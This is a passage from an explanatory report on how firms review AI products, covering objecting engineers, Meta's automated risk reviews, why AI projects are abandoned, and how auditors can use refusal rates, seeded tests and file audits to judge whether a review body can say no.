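The usual countermeasure is to pay reviewers, and fund their tests, from outside the unit. These studies provide no direct evidence that this produces better decisions, and it can leave reviewers isolated. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Reorganisations make the isolation worse, because ethics staff who relied on personal contacts had to start again after each one. The intern had three bosses in three months. Reviewers therefore need a guaranteed place in the product schedule as well as separate pay, so that their access doesn't depend on whom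 they know.

### The objector takes the risk

One man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch one day, and would have had no protection when he reported it. Participants also said that people from marginalised backgrounds often felt a stronger duty to speak up and faced more hostility when they did.

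Engineers told Widder and colleagues that raising concerns had endangered their jobs or careers. One objected to software that rounded off property coordinates, because it would wrongly deny some people insurance. He suggested that the program return "maybe" for properties near a boundary so that someone could check them. The client refused, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Another engineer raised a concern in the aid sector, and a director told them that their career there was more or less over.

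People with savings and no dependants found it easier to object, while people on work visas found it harder because losing a job could mean leaving the country. Few objections may therefore reflect employees' personal circumstances rather than their opinion of the product.

Refusal by one person sometimes works, and it is most effective when that person is hard to replace. An engineer on a hospital-software project refused to put patients at risk with a rushed update and told a manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered. Another engineer believed his resignation had doomed a project because nobody else on it could write the software properly. But when a third turned down a contract, the company hired someone else.

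*The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* (2023) drew on interviews with 40 developers and found that they had some authority to intervene for ethical reasons, though this varied. It also found that they often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

These interviews are several years old, and engineers may have less bargaining power now. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees recalled that even after the 2008 crash, every developer he knew who lost a job found another within a week or two. In May 2026 Meta cut about 10% of its staff, according to InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters investigation. But it cancelled preparations for a second round, partly because employees openly resisted. They were defending their own jobs rather than objecting to a product, but the episode suggests that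 employees acting together can change a plan that none of them could change alone.

A firm should worry if its review files contain no written objections from junior staff, or if most of the people who objected have left. It can check what happened to objectors in the two years after they objected, though if there were only five, a single resignation proves little.

The countermeasure is protected objection, a written right to refuse certain work without penalty. One engineer described an employer whose policy let anyone decline to work on software for military use. Such a policy protects the employee but doesn't stop the project. Another engineer, who had moved to different work, said he hadn't stopped the project but hadn't contributed to it either. An employee who opts out should therefore also be able to send the objection to the review body and get a written answer.

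A review body can also require a different member to argue for refusal at each meeting, so that nobody gets a reputation for being difficult. These studies tested neither measure. The first at least removes a danger that participants described, but assigned objections could easily become a performance that everyone knows is insincere.

### Nobody owns the decision

Most of the product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed didn't think they decided what happens to a product, though engineers and ethics staff often say they do. They saw themselves as "guardrails" who apply standards set by senior management, and they passed difficult questions upwards if they raised them at all. Some, usually at larger companies with many specialised teams, assumed that another team had already dealt with ethics. One trusted that colleagues had approved a tool, since so many teams had to see a product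 before it went to market.

At the insurer, the legal department might confirm that no law bans the voice software, the security team might check who can open the recordings, and the data team might compare error rates between accents. The claims director sees three approvals and signs the contract. The teams have done their work honestly, but no one has considered whether the insurer should judge people by their voices.

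To find out whether a firm has this problem, someone can separately ask five people on a project who could stop it. If they give five different names, probably none of the people they name thinks stopping it is their job.

The firm can counter this by having one person sign a statement explaining why the system should exist for its stated purpose. It can also require an executive who overrules a no-go to give written reasons, so that the executive can't claim another department made the decision.

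Smith and colleagues' survey provides some indirect support for clear rules. Commitment from leaders, written principles and written policies were each associated with greater use of every responsible practice on its list. The strongest association was for adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The odds of doing this testing were about 14 times as high when there was a policy on generative AI.

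The figure of 14.44 is a ratio of odds, which compare the number of people who do something with the number who don't. If 5% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, multiplying the odds by 14.44 would raise the share to 43%, which is just under nine times as many people, not 14. That is still a big difference, but the policy may not have caused it, because a company that cares about safety will tend to have both the policy and the testing. The survey also relied on people's own reports, and only about half of the respondents were product managers. Its eight practices included audits, training and documentation, but not refusing to build or release a product. The results are evidence that more checking happens where there are clear rules, but they don't show whether those rules help anyone stop a project.

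### A question of purpose becomes a technical fault

Widder and colleagues sorted engineers' concerns by how much of the business each one called into question.

| What the engineer objected to | Example | Could changing the software answer the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | Wrong data in a safety simulation for cranes | Yes, and the company investigated at once |
| A feature | An app that tracked workers' locations all the time | Largely, by switching tracking off away from the site, but the manager said this was too much work |
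| A whole product | A model to find people likely to take on debts they couldn't sustain | No |
| The business itself | Payday lending | No |

Companies find it much easier to act on the first two kinds of objection, so employees have a reason to present the other two as bugs or missing features. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This tactic is good when the product is worth making, but improving a model that finds people who will accept ruinous loans makes it do more damage.

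Engineers also like a target they can meet. When an ethics worker recommended tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked whether they needed a score of 80% or 85%. Nobody can give such a score for whether a lender should seek out people who can't afford its loans. Several of Ali and colleagues' participants had seen a case where the right solution was not to use AI for the feature.

When employees recast an ethical concern as a business argument, they may stop a project only temporarily. A researcher in Widder and colleagues' study worried that software for identifying people from their faces would lead to surveillance. He persuaded his managers to work instead on verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person, by arguing that the team was too small for the harder task. If the company hired more people, his argument would no longer apply, and managers may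 never learn that anyone had objected to surveillance.

This pressure is visible in the meeting minutes, as discussion moves from whether to build the system to how to improve it. At the first meeting, someone asks whether the insurer should score people's voices. By the third, the action item is to reduce the error rate for regional accents.

To prevent this, the secretary can record each objection in the objector's own words and keep it open until the review body answers it. Before accepting a technical fix, reviewers should ask whether the objection would remain if the fix worked perfectly. There is no evidence yet that these steps change decisions, but they take almost no effort and would make the insurer's change of subject obvious.

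### Meta's automated reviews

For years, people at Meta had to approve new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before they could reach billions of users. They checked for privacy risks, harm to children and the spread of misleading or toxic content. An agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection regulator, has required privacy reviews since 2012. The reviews covered more than whether a feature should exist, but they gave someone outside the product team a chance to ask how it could go wrong.

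*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, May 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then itself confirm that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team would decide whether to ask. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

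Meta said the change would streamline decisions, that it was automating only low-risk ones, and that human experts would still handle novel and complex issues. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the internal documents, which covered AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Allyn and Bond say Meta was considering automation in these areas, so the documents don't show that it went ahead in all of them. EMARKETER also cites an earlier report, from February 2025, that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

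Automating 90% of reviews isn't necessarily reckless. In the earlier example of a firm with 2,000 proposals, the triggers let 89% go ahead, and the facts of each proposal determined whether people reviewed it. At Meta, the team that wanted to launch largely made that decision. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is not the main thing Meta evaluates them on. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Allyn and Bond report that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch.

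The form of the instant decision also matters. EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* points out that a risk assessment can lead a company to change course altogether. A list of requirements sets out how to launch, which helps only if launching is the right decision. EMARKETER describes the system as deciding whether a project can be approved, so it may be able to withhold approval, but that would still differ from a person concluding that the project shouldn't exist.

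In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* cites reports of more than 100 job cuts. In a memo to staff, Michel Protti, Meta's compliance and privacy chief for products, attributed the cuts to the move from manual reviews to a more automated process. According to People Matters, he repeated that human judgement would remain critical for novel and complex issues. With fewer experienced reviewers, however, Meta would find it harder to return to manual review if the software proved unreliable.

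By March 2026 AI was a core part of the programme. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, writes that it finds relevant legal requirements, prefills documents and looks for problems throughout development, which makes reviews faster and more accurate. Checking throughout development could solve the problem of late review, because a team would learn of a risk while it could still change the design. Prefilled documents are more worrying. Someone who has to write down what a product is for may notice that the answer is embarrassing, but is less likely to notice when approving a paragraph that software wrote.

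According to Meta, an independent committee of its board of directors also meets at least quarterly to oversee privacy and product compliance. Such a committee can ask whether the review programme works, but it can't examine every launch.

It is too early to say whether the automated reviews are worse. Meta told Allyn and Bond that it audits automated decisions on projects that people haven't assessed. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know how often those audits reverse a decision, and whether the product is already in use when they do. InternetUA reports that major technical incidents and possible data leaks at Meta rose by 40%, but that figure concerns the company's wider use of AI and isn't reliable evidence about its risk reviews. The same article reports that the number of new or updated features reaching users rose by 36% in a year, which supports Meta's case for automation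 because the old review teams would have had far more to read.

### The case against gatekeepers

Some people would rather have fixed rules and trained developers than a body that approves each project, partly because approval causes delay. If reviewers take three months to approve the clinic's model for sorting patients' messages, messages about chest pain will wait behind requests for repeat prescriptions for another three months. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that there is a limit to what people can do in a given time and that automated systems could reduce duplicated work. She also wanted people to check those systems.

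A director at a large technology company made a similar argument when he spoke to Ali and colleagues. He said he had never consulted the fairness team because a small team couldn't audit every product, and ethical problems rarely surfaced at such a well-managed company. Academics, however, had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He was probably right about the small team's capacity, but his confidence that ethical problems were rare shows why a firm shouldn't leave each unit to judge itself.

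Critics also say that gatekeeping encourages teams to hide their projects. If a review takes six weeks, some teams will avoid it by describing a new product as an update to an old one, which takes five minutes. None of these studies measured concealment. The teams that came late to Ali and colleagues' participants may have been avoiding them, but they may equally have been busy or unaware that the reviewers existed.

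There is better evidence that specialist reviewers can make builders feel less responsible. Smith and colleagues found product managers who did nothing because they believed a dedicated team was handling ethics. Ali and colleagues heard of product teams that called the work "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of it to ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model. The start-up workshop that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied instead drew on developers' knowledge of their daily work, which a governance officer wouldn't have. At least for products that should exist, this is a promising way to share responsibility.

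Fixed rules have advantages. If the insurer had had a rule against judging claimants by their voices, it would have turned the sales representative away without a hearing. A rule also applies equally to a junior engineer's idea and the chief executive's favourite project, unless someone grants an exception. But somebody still has to decide whether a new product falls under a rule, and without a review body that will often be the product team.

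The evidence for relying on training is weaker. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 43% of respondents had taken training in ethical or responsible AI. Training may well help developers who don't notice the ethical decisions they make. But the engineers in Widder and colleagues' study had already noticed a problem, and many lacked the power to do anything about it. The researchers recruited people with ethical concerns, so their study can't show how many engineers would miss a problem without training.

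A few of Ali and colleagues' participants worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development and had a committee for sensitive cases. They usually liked this arrangement because it caught problems that untrained colleagues would have missed. Participants elsewhere had mixed feelings about checklists. They didn't expect a checklist alone to change a product, but thought it could bring in an expert who would start a proper conversation with the team.

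None of these studies compared gatekeeping directly with rules and training. On the available evidence, a firm should use fixed rules for cases it has already decided and keep a review body with a veto for serious new ones. The product team should present its case to that body and answer for the system afterwards. This wouldn't remove the delay, but it would make it harder for the people who know the product best to treat its purpose as someone else's responsibility.

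## How to tell whether a review can say no

Suppose a company tells a customer that its review body has examined 200 AI proposals and approved them all. The reviewers may be careful and receive sensible proposals, or they may approve anything. The list of approvals would look the same in both cases. To tell the difference, someone has to find out what happens to proposals that deserve refusal, including those that never reach a decision.

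A list of stopped projects can mislead too, because firms drop projects for many reasons that have nothing to do with a review.

### Why AI projects stop

Chappidi and Singh read about 160 papers, reports and news articles on why organisations decide against AI systems. They sorted the reasons into six groups, then looked for those reasons in two sets of real cases.

One set came from AIAAIC, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. Chappidi and Singh searched the owners' responses for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped" and found 143 entries. They removed 52, including those where the owner had only updated the system or had later brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems, about 4% of the database. The owners had deployed 77 of these (85%) before abandoning them.

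The other set came from a survey of people who help design, build or run AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 systems that an organisation had abandoned and five that went ahead although the respondent thought the organisation should have stopped.

| Reason for stopping | Database cases (91) | Survey cases (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from users, staff or others | 45 | 8 |
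| Legal concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development | 23 | 14 |
| Priorities and other organisational matters | 10 | 9 |
| Too little money, time or skill | 4 | 9 |

A case can have several reasons. These counts come from the paper's summary table, but the paper's text gives different database counts for four reasons: 48 for feedback, 38 for legal concerns, 26 for development and 3 for organisational matters. The four most common reasons are in the same order in both.

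The two columns differ so much because their cases came from different sources. People add a system to AIAAIC when it causes harm or controversy, so most of its entries involve ethical concerns and systems already in use. The survey picked up projects that ended quietly, such as an in-house language model that cost too much. Its sample is small and was recruited through professional networks, so it can't show how often firms abandon projects for any given reason. But it shows that an ordinary project may be abandoned without anyone having raised an ethical objection.

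Most respondents also said their organisation had no formal process for deciding whether to build an AI system. In the five cases that went ahead, respondents cited no ethical concerns and mostly thought the system wouldn't work well or the organisation couldn't support it. One had warned a client that software for extracting details from leases would make things up, but the client wanted AI anyway.

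A firm that abandoned 12 projects because the data was poor shouldn't present them as 12 refusals. An auditor has to ask who stopped each project and why, and a public statement may not give the full answer. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, worried that it spread misinformation. When Stanford took the model offline, the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it, according to Chappidi and Singh.

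*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to make an organisation give up an algorithm. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems by the time of writing, and the other 16 were still running. These figures don't show that 60% of such campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose cases with a good public record. They also counted a product as abandoned if one customer had dropped it, even if others kept it.

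Most of the abandoned systems had already been deployed. Their owners usually made the decision, and few explained it, but many were under pressure by then. Oregon's human services department decided to halt a pilot that predicted child maltreatment after four years of work, two weeks after an Associated Press story. When owners resisted, court cases took years. Lawyers for people whose care Idaho had cut spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

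We can't tell from these cases how often internal reviewers refuse a system, because systems that are never built rarely attract campaigns against them. The cases do suggest checking who raised the objections that stopped a firm's projects. If every objection came from a journalist, a regulator or an angry customer, the firm's own reviewers haven't yet shown that they can stop a project.

An auditor should also ask what the firm did for people the system had already assessed. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned a deployed system never reviewed its past decisions. Employers, for instance, did not rescreen rejected résumés.

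### Refusal rates that outsiders can see

Refusal rates are hard to compare across companies because neither Microsoft nor IBM publishes one. Outside business, Stanford's grant panel refused nothing in its first year.

In 2015, the full committees that review health research in Britain rejected 5% of applications at first review, approved 5% as they stood, approved 19% with minor conditions and sent back 71% for revision. Because 95% of applications did not get unconditional approval, the low rejection rate alone doesn't show that the committees were lenient.

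A 5% refusal rate may not be a good benchmark for a firm. These committees mainly protect people who take part in studies, lose no revenue when they refuse a study, and see far more cases. According to the Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025*, sponsors submitted 3,783 applications that year, 1,028 of them commercial. With thousands of cases, the refusal rate shouldn't vary much by chance. But a firm that reviews 40 proposals a year and refuses 5% in the long run will refuse none in about 13% of years.

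The data ethics committee of West Midlands Police, in England, is a closer match. The force has its own data lab, which builds tools for officers much as a product team builds them for customers. The committee, which includes academics and other outsiders, advises whether each project should go ahead or change, under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019). It can recommend rejection, but the chief constable decides.

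The committee publishes most of its minutes and papers, so a patient reader could count its recommendations. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* describes projects but doesn't count the recommendations. The panel, as the committee is now called, examined a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls, and the force changed it to tell callers they weren't talking to a person and to let them reach one. The panel also asked the developers of an algorithm that estimates the risk from stalkers to do more work and come back.

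*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) draws on the committee's minutes and on interviews about the committee with 26 people, including members, police staff and community representatives. Oswald has chaired the committee since it began, so this is not an independent evaluation, though it includes plenty of criticism.

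The interviews contain good evidence that the committee can affect a project. The committee repeatedly objected that a model meant to predict who would commit a gun or knife offence within two years had too low a score, at 54%. The developers later found an error in the code, and the true figure was much lower. The police shelved the model, partly because of the committee. The committee's advice can also work like a veto if enough people treat it as one. A police interviewee complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for the committee's permission, which the rules don't require.

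No public document records, project by project, whether the police followed the committee's advice. Some committee members didn't know either. One hoped that the projects they had stopped hearing about had been dropped, but wasn't sure. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024), the chair asked that March whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings.

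The committee may also have missed an important fall in the precision of a model that forecasts serious reoffending. The model's accuracy was 92%, but its precision, the share of flagged people whom it flagged correctly, had fallen to 38%, so about six in ten of the people it flagged were flagged wrongly. The police gave the committee an evaluation containing these figures in November 2022, and Oswald and colleagues found no comment in the minutes on the fall. The minutes aren't a word-for-word record, so members may have discussed it. Either way, a count of refusals would not have revealed the problem.

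The most worrying evidence for a legitimacy review comes from a police interviewee, who recalled the committee starting to discuss whether the police should use drones at all. The interviewee said this was not for the committee to determine, because the decision had already been made. A committee member thought the committee should be free to comment on anything. If the interviewee's view prevails, the committee can influence how the police use a technology but can't recommend against using it. A firm's auditor should look for the same restriction, which may not be in the written rules.

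### Why a low refusal rate proves little

Imagine two firms, each with 20 ideas in a year that deserve refusal.

| What happened to the 20 ideas | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff dropped the idea before submitting it | 8 | 0 |
| The team withdrew it after the reviewers' questions | 5 | 0 |
| The team changed it enough to make it acceptable | 4 | 0 |
| The review body refused it | 2 | 2 |
| It went ahead | 1 | 18 |

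If each review body decides 200 proposals, both firms have a refusal rate of 1%. Firm A stopped or fixed 19 of the 20 ideas, and Firm B stopped two.

A review may refuse few projects because its earlier refusals deter staff from proposing similar ones. After Google's lending committee told staff to skip all deals involving creditworthiness, it probably had fewer such deals to refuse, even though its position had become stricter. But a rubber-stamp committee can also claim deterrence, and the claim is hard to disprove. An auditor should ask for examples, such as an email in which a salesperson turns down a client because of an earlier no-go.

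Staff may also avoid the review and build the system anyway. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had found AI agents running that nobody had approved. The paper calls the figure rough because the survey was done for a company that sells control tools. Still, a firm can't credit its review with deterring bad ideas until it has checked for unapproved systems.

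A high refusal rate is just as hard to interpret. It might mean reviewers are strict, or that nobody screens out hopeless ideas earlier. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that "a count of stops is not a score". If a firm rewards reviewers for refusals, they can refuse small projects that nobody will defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop the project.

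That is good advice for most safety problems but less so for legitimacy. If the home insurer's reviewers had asked for a clearer letter to claimants and a test across accents, the decision on the voice software would count as changed after a challenge, but honest people would still wait for their money because of how they sound. So a review body that has changed many projects but refused none hasn't shown that it can say no.

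### What 200 approvals can show

A long run of approvals is more suspicious the more of the proposals deserved refusal. Suppose 5% did, and the review body rejects half of those. Each proposal then has a 2.5% chance of a no-go, and the chance of 200 approvals in a row is 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If a firm has that record, almost certainly either its reviewers catch fewer than half of the bad proposals or fewer than 5% of its proposals are bad.

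Now suppose that only 0.2% of proposals deserved refusal. With the same reviewers, each proposal has a 0.1% chance of a no-go, so the same record of 200 approvals becomes likely, with a probability of 82%.

We can't tell from the approvals whether good reviewers saw hardly any bad proposals or poor reviewers saw many. The chance of a no-go depends only on the share of proposals that deserve refusal multiplied by the share of those that the reviewers catch. If 5% of proposals deserved refusal but the reviewers caught only 2% of those, each proposal would have the same 0.1% chance of a no-go, and the chance of 200 approvals would again be 82%.

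If a review correctly refuses more than about 1.5% of proposals, it will approve 200 in a row less than 5% of the time. An auditor can use this after independently judging a random sample of the proposals. If 10% of the sample deserved refusal, the reviewers are probably catching less than 15% of the bad proposals.

This arithmetic assumes that the reviewers never refuse a good proposal and that their decisions are independent of one another. If they sometimes refuse good ones, 200 approvals in a row are even less likely, so the record looks more suspicious.

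### Seeded tests

A more direct method is a seeded test, in which someone submits a fake proposal that should be refused and checks whether the reviewers refuse it. Airports do something similar when they send fake weapons through their scanners.

Suppose an auditor submits ten during a year.

| Chance of catching each bad proposal | Chance of approving all ten | Chance of catching three or more |
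|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 20% | 11% | 32% |
| 5% | 60% | 1% |

A body that approves all ten test cases almost certainly catches fewer than half of such cases. One catch proves little, because the body in the bottom row has a 40% chance of catching at least one. Three catches would be a reasonable pass mark for telling the top row from the bottom. Ten tests can't measure a mediocre body's catch rate precisely, so a firm that wants to know whether its reviewers catch 20% or 40% will need many more.

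The tests are useful only if some of the proposals are hard to catch, since any reviewer will catch an outrageous one. For the insurer, an easy test might be software that predicts which claimants will give up if the company delays their payment. A harder one might look like an ordinary staffing tool, except for a line in the sales forecast showing that buyers will use it to find employees likely to join a union. Other proposals could have a respectable purpose but no way to measure the target, or an appeals process that can't change the outcome.

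Before submitting any test proposals, the auditor should ask three people outside the firm to judge each one separately, and submit only the proposals that all three would refuse. Otherwise, the reviewers may approve a proposal because they disagree with the auditor about its merits, not because they are unable to say no.

A body that refuses everything would pass this test, so the auditor should also submit some sound proposals that look alarming. The clinic's model for sorting patients' messages would be a good one. If the reviewers refuse most of these proposals, they are reacting to the subject matter.

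Reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not when. One director and the auditor should keep the list of test proposals, and end each test before anyone spends money on the project or promises it to a customer. The firm should use the results to assess the review body and keep them out of individual appraisals, or reviewers will start hunting for fakes. A start-up that reviews six proposals a year can't hide ten fake ones among them, but it could give its reviewers a set of old cases from other companies, with the names and outcomes removed. The reviewers would know it was an exercise, so the results would only show how well they can review when they try.

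Rosenbacke and colleagues, Chappidi and Singh, and Oswald and colleagues didn't try seeded tests, so the case for the tests here rests on arithmetic. Seeded tests also leave out the pressures that turn a review into a formality, such as when a vice-president has already promised the product to investors. A body might therefore catch all ten fake products and still approve the chief executive's favourite project.

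### Whether a no holds

Seeded tests show whether reviewers notice a bad proposal. The firm also needs to know whether the project stops when they refuse it.

A company can run a drill to test whether a refusal takes effect. With a director's permission, the review body withdraws approval from a real but unimportant feature while an outside observer watches. The observer checks whether the release system blocks the next version, whether the project manager can get around the block by asking a friend in engineering, and, if customers already use the feature, how long it takes to switch it off for all of them. Many firms will find that the refusal is recorded on the form but has no other effect.

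A drill can't show whether the review body would hold out against a powerful executive. The best evidence is a past refusal that made the firm give up something valuable, so the auditor should list every no-go by the revenue the firm expected from the project. If the body has refused 15 projects and all of them were small, its veto may work only on people without influence. One refusal of a product that a senior executive badly wanted is stronger evidence than 14 refusals of small projects.

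An organization can have a power and never use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023. The regulator used many of its powers but never the strongest.

### An audit of the files

The auditor should choose which cases to read, because a review body that picks its own examples will pick the refusal it is proud of. There are usually few refusals, withdrawals and overrides, so the auditor can read all of them, plus a random sample of approvals. If reviewers made a serious mistake in 10% of approvals, a sample of 30 would include none of those mistakes only 4% of the time. If they made one in 2%, that would happen 55% of the time. Finding none is therefore strong evidence against frequent mistakes, but not against occasional ones.

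The auditor needs:

- the inventory of AI systems, including agents and tools the firm bought, to compare with the list of cases that reached review;
- every version of each sampled proposal, from first submission to release;
- the objections, the replies and the names of those who disagreed;
- withdrawn proposals, and what each team did next;
- overrides, with signatures and reasons;
- conditions of approval, and the evidence that someone met them;
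- system logs showing when reviewers received and opened each file;
- complaints and incidents involving approved systems.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a decision record that would supply much of this information. It lists who provided the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, and who decided. It also states whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. The firm must write the challenge down before it acts. An objection added a week after the launch couldn't have changed anything, but it would make the firm look as though it had listened. Computer timestamps will usually show that the objection was added late.

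An auditor should judge a decision by what the firm knew at the time, because the outcome may not show whether an approval was reasonable or reckless. The auditor should therefore read the original file before learning what happened to the product.

From these records the auditor can compute six measures.

| Measure | How to compute it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Changes after a challenge | Share of proposals whose purpose, data, customers or safeguards changed after a written objection | Teams change only notices and wording |
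| Withdrawals | Share that teams withdrew, and how many of those launched later | Withdrawn projects reappear as "updates" |
| Overrides | Share of no-gos that an executive reversed | Executives reverse the expensive ones, or give no reasons |
| Conditions met | Share of conditions met on time, with evidence from outside the team | Deadlines pass and the product stays on sale |
| Time spent | Typical reviewing hours for serious and for routine cases | Both take 20 minutes |
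| Reasons for refusal | Share of no-gos based on the system's purpose or the firm's right to the power | Every refusal concerns cost, law or accuracy |

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI laboratories to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They treat a widening gap only as a warning, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. They also expect firms to manipulate both numbers once anyone cares about them, for example by starting the clock late. An auditor should use raw logs and look for reviews that were too short for anyone to have read the documents, such as a 90-page file approved 11 minutes after the reviewers opened it.

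### Reading the results together

In the earlier example, a firm's triggers sent 224 proposals to review in a year. Suppose the firm reports that it refused three of them, a refusal rate of 1.3%. The auditor reads the files and finds that:

- the reviewers actually issued five no-gos, and an executive overrode two, including the one on the firm's largest project of the year;
- teams withdrew 12 proposals, and later launched five of them as updates to existing products;
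- teams changed 40 proposals after an objection, but 26 of them only by adding a notice or rewording a policy;
- 50 conditions fell due, and someone outside the project team had checked 20.

The firm's own figure understates the review's effect. The review led to three refusals, seven lasting withdrawals and 14 real changes, for a total of 24 proposals, or 11%. It was also easier to evade than anyone had admitted. Seven projects went ahead after a no-go or a withdrawal, more than twice the number the firm refused.

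The firm can close the "update" route by treating a withdrawn project that comes back as if it had been refused. The two overrides need a closer look. If the executive answered the reviewers' main objection in writing, the system may be working as the firm designed it. If the file contains only "approved for commercial reasons", the veto failed when it mattered most. The firm also doesn't know whether the approvals that depend on the 30 unchecked conditions are still valid.

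The files can't show whether the 24 affected proposals were the ones that most deserved attention. The reviewers may have spent the year improving harmless products while approving a seriously harmful one. The random sample of approvals gives some indication of whether this happened, and the seeded tests give a better one.

No single warning sign is enough to show that a review can't reject a project. A small firm may have refused nothing because all eight of its proposals were fine. A short review may follow months of informal discussion. The evidence is strong when several signs appear together, such as when a review body has approved everything for three years, failed its seeded tests and never received a written objection from its own members.

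### What an outsider can ask

Customers, investors and job applicants seldom get to see these files. They can still ask the firm who is able to stop a project, and check the answer against four requirements from *Who Can Say No?*:

- **A named owner.** A person with the authority to decide, not a committee or a job title.
- **A date.** When the arrangement started, or when it will.
- **A number.** Something another person could check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
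- **A stop that someone has used or tested.** An independent observer should have watched any test. If neither has happened, the firm should admit it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote these requirements mainly for the laboratories that build the most powerful AI models, but they also want answers from hospitals, banks and other companies that use AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in firms keeping such records. The authors also acknowledge that the theories they draw on don't establish that their proposals will work. The requirements are still useful because they make vague answers easy to spot.

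The statement "Our responsible AI committee carefully reviews all high-impact systems" meets none of them. This invented answer meets all four: "Since 1 March, Ana Ruiz, our chief risk officer, has been able to stop any AI product before or after release. She and her team have reviewed 61 proposals. Nine changed after an objection, and we refused one. In June our auditors watched her switch off a live feature, which took four hours."

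A firm could lie about all of this, but a false name, date or number is easier to catch than a false claim to be careful. The outsider can ask to speak to Ruiz and the auditors. It would also help to ask what the one refused project was, whether it was refused because of its purpose, and who had wanted it.

A firm that has never refused anything can still give a decent answer by saying so. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather read "we have not yet stopped anything" than a description of a process. A buyer who gets that reply could ask the firm to run a drill and ten seeded tests before the contract begins.
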